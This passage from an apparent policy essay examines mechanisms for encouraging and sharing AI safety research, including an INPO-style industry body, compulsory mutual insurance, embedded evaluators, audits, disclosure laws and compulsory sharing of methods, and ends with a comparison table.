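Before the end of 1979, the nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experts, some from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It also studies accidents and near misses and shares the lessons with all its members. INPO grades the plants and tells the companies' chief executives the results in private, which embarrasses badly run companies in front of the others.

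In 1980 the owners also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, which means that its customers own it. NEIL first covered the cost of buying electricity while a damaged reactor was out of use, and later covered damage to the plants as well. It requires its members to belong to INPO and has used INPO's grades in setting premiums, so a bad inspection can raise a member's premium.

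Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. The industry's own efforts probably helped, but the federal regulator had also tightened its rules, so it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to INPO. INPO's inspections also missed some dangers. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining.

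AI developers may have a similar interest in one another's safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together within about two months of the attack on Hugging Face. They may have wanted to protect a shared reputation, but they may also have hoped to influence new regulation.

An AI version of INPO would probably achieve less, for several reasons. Most American electricity companies were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers and could recover safety costs through regulated prices. They could show another company how their plants worked without losing business, but an AI developer that did the same might reveal a valuable training method. Reactors also changed slowly enough for inspectors to apply a lesson from one plant at another years later. Finally, a regulator that could close a plant backed INPO. The Frontier Model Forum has no such support, and the companies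 most likely to cause an accident might never join.

Shared reputation also works only for failures the public hears about. If news of an accident would hurt all developers, they share an interest in preventing the accident, but also in hiding it.

### Compulsory insurance through a mutual

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout proposes that governments require a few leading developers to carry insurance against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The law would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual like NEIL, which would also act as a joint research venture.

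In an earlier example, no company would pay alone for a $10 million method that saved each of five companies $4 million by preventing accidents. A mutual insurer that covered all five would save $20 million in claims, so it could fund the research and share the results with every member. It could also inspect the developers and charge careless ones higher premiums. If the law made developers liable for harm to the public, the insurer would take some of that harm into account too. It might reduce both the knowledge spillover and the harm externality, which few other remedies do.

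Several competing insurers would have less reason to pay for the research, because each would cover only some of the developers and the other insurers would benefit for free. Insurers have also sometimes underpriced risks to win customers. Trout would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover. A company insured this way would in effect be paying its own claims, and nobody outside it would have a reason to check its safety.

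Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that will not bear the loss has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that break safety rules. Trout judges insurance by whether these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. The evidence from other industries is mixed. Some insurers have funded safety research and spread good practice, while others have encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information.

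A mutual for AI would face a harder task than NEIL, which mainly covers its members' own losses. The worst AI accidents would hurt other people, so the insurer's incentive to prevent them would depend on courts making developers pay and on the policy's limit. If a disaster caused $100 billion of harm and the policy paid at most $20 billion, the mutual would receive only a fifth of the benefit of preventing it. The mutual would also have to set premiums for disasters that have never happened, so its research might concentrate on accidents common enough to price.

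### Embedded evaluators, audits and disclosure

Money alone cannot help researchers who lack access to AI developers' models and practices. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers give independent evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees. The evaluators could come from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and would see training processes and internal safety practices as well as finished models. Anthropic said it would do this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

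Evaluators with this access could trace a failure to a mistake in training, which someone testing the commercial product could not do. They could also confirm a developer's safety claims without revealing its methods to rivals, so buyers could reward real improvements. But if a contract forbids them to publish, other developers will learn nothing from their findings. A developer that can choose or dismiss its evaluators may also get gentler reports.

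Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to check their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, but auditors hired and paid by AI developers have the same conflict of interest.

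Candid evaluators may also create legal trouble for the companies that give them access. The FTC plans to demand testimony from METR as part of its investigation of AI companies, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Investigators may have good reasons for this, but developers might show evaluators less if they expect the findings to reach a prosecutor. To address a similar problem in aviation, the United States lets pilots report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish them. Pilots who report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

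Voluntary commitments depend on a company's willingness to keep them. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump that included an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no deadlines or penalties. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies would hire an auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. It is hard to know how much the audits will add until the companies publish what the auditors may see and disclose.

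Some laws already impose safety duties on AI developers. Since August 2025, the European Union has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois also has a frontier safety law.

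The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would require developers to publish information about their models, report incidents, and submit to independent verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original bill would have replaced the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. In November, one of its two authors released an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

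These laws mainly require companies to describe and manage risks. They do not generally require developers to share safety methods with rivals, and California's law lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish. The laws can still increase research indirectly. Outside researchers can learn from incident reports which problems occur in practice, and a duty to reduce serious risks gives developers a reason to find cheaper ways of doing so. But as with the minimum standards in Tsoy's model, a duty has no effect on companies that would have done as much anyway.

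### Does compulsory sharing discourage research?

A law could go further and require developers to share their safety methods. Whether this would reduce their safety research depends on how they profit from that research.

The method described earlier for protecting AI agents from hijacking cost $20 million to develop, and nobody would develop it if rivals could copy it at once. Suppose it earns its only owner an extra $2.5 million a month. If the law required the owner to share it, but only after nine months, the owner would earn $22.5 million first, so the research would still be worth doing. Everyone else would get the method after nine months instead of waiting for a leak. But a delay that is right for one method will be too short for another, and other developers' customers remain unprotected during the delay.

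Compulsory sharing discourages research less when the developer gains nothing from secrecy, as with the report on a training failure. The company investigated the failure to repair its own model, and would do so again even if it had to share the report.

A duty to publish flaws can backfire if a developer can avoid it by not testing. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, and that repairing the flaw would save the developer $10 million. The test is worth $2 million on average, so the developer runs it. If the developer must publish any flaw it finds, and publication would cost it $8 million in lawsuits and lost sales, the test is worth only $400,000. The developer then skips the test, and no one learns of any flaw it would have found.

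A law can prevent this by requiring the test as well as the report, as the EU does for the most powerful models. It could also let companies report confidentially to a regulator, which would pass on the lesson without naming the company. Making companies liable for harm from flaws they should have found gives them another reason to look for them.

Public money can remove the conflict altogether. A funder that pays the full cost of developing a method can require the researchers to publish it, because they do not need to profit from keeping it secret. The exceptions are results that would help someone misuse a model or tempt developers to release a system they were holding back.

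The table matches each remedy with the failure it addresses best.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it needs to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Harm to people who are not customers | Funders who can find work that companies would not do | Replaces private spending |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Too little reward for a useful result | A result that judges can specify and check | Rewards passing a test that measures the wrong thing |
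| Patent buyouts | High prices or restrictions that keep a method from spreading | A patent and honest bids | Ignores the public's gain, or overpays for profitable work |
| Joint research | Knowledge spillovers and duplicated work | Willing members and clear antitrust rules | Leaders use shared standards against smaller rivals |
| Testing each other's models | Developers' blind spots | Permission to test the most dangerous models | Leaves out internal models |
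| Shared inspections, as at INPO | Damage that one company's accident does to the others | Wide membership and a regulator behind it | Members hide failures or refuse to join |
| Compulsory insurance through a mutual | Knowledge spillovers and unpaid harm | Liability and premiums that reflect risk | Moral hazard, or losses far above the policy limit |
| Embedded evaluators and audits | Outsiders' lack of access and buyers' inability to check claims | Independent pay and the right to publish | Evaluators become too close to the developer |
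| Duties to report incidents and disclose risks | Repeated mistakes and hidden dangers | A duty to test as well as to report | Companies avoid looking for flaws |
| Compulsory sharing of methods | Methods that protect only one developer's customers | Public funding or a delay before sharing | Removes the profit that paid for the research |
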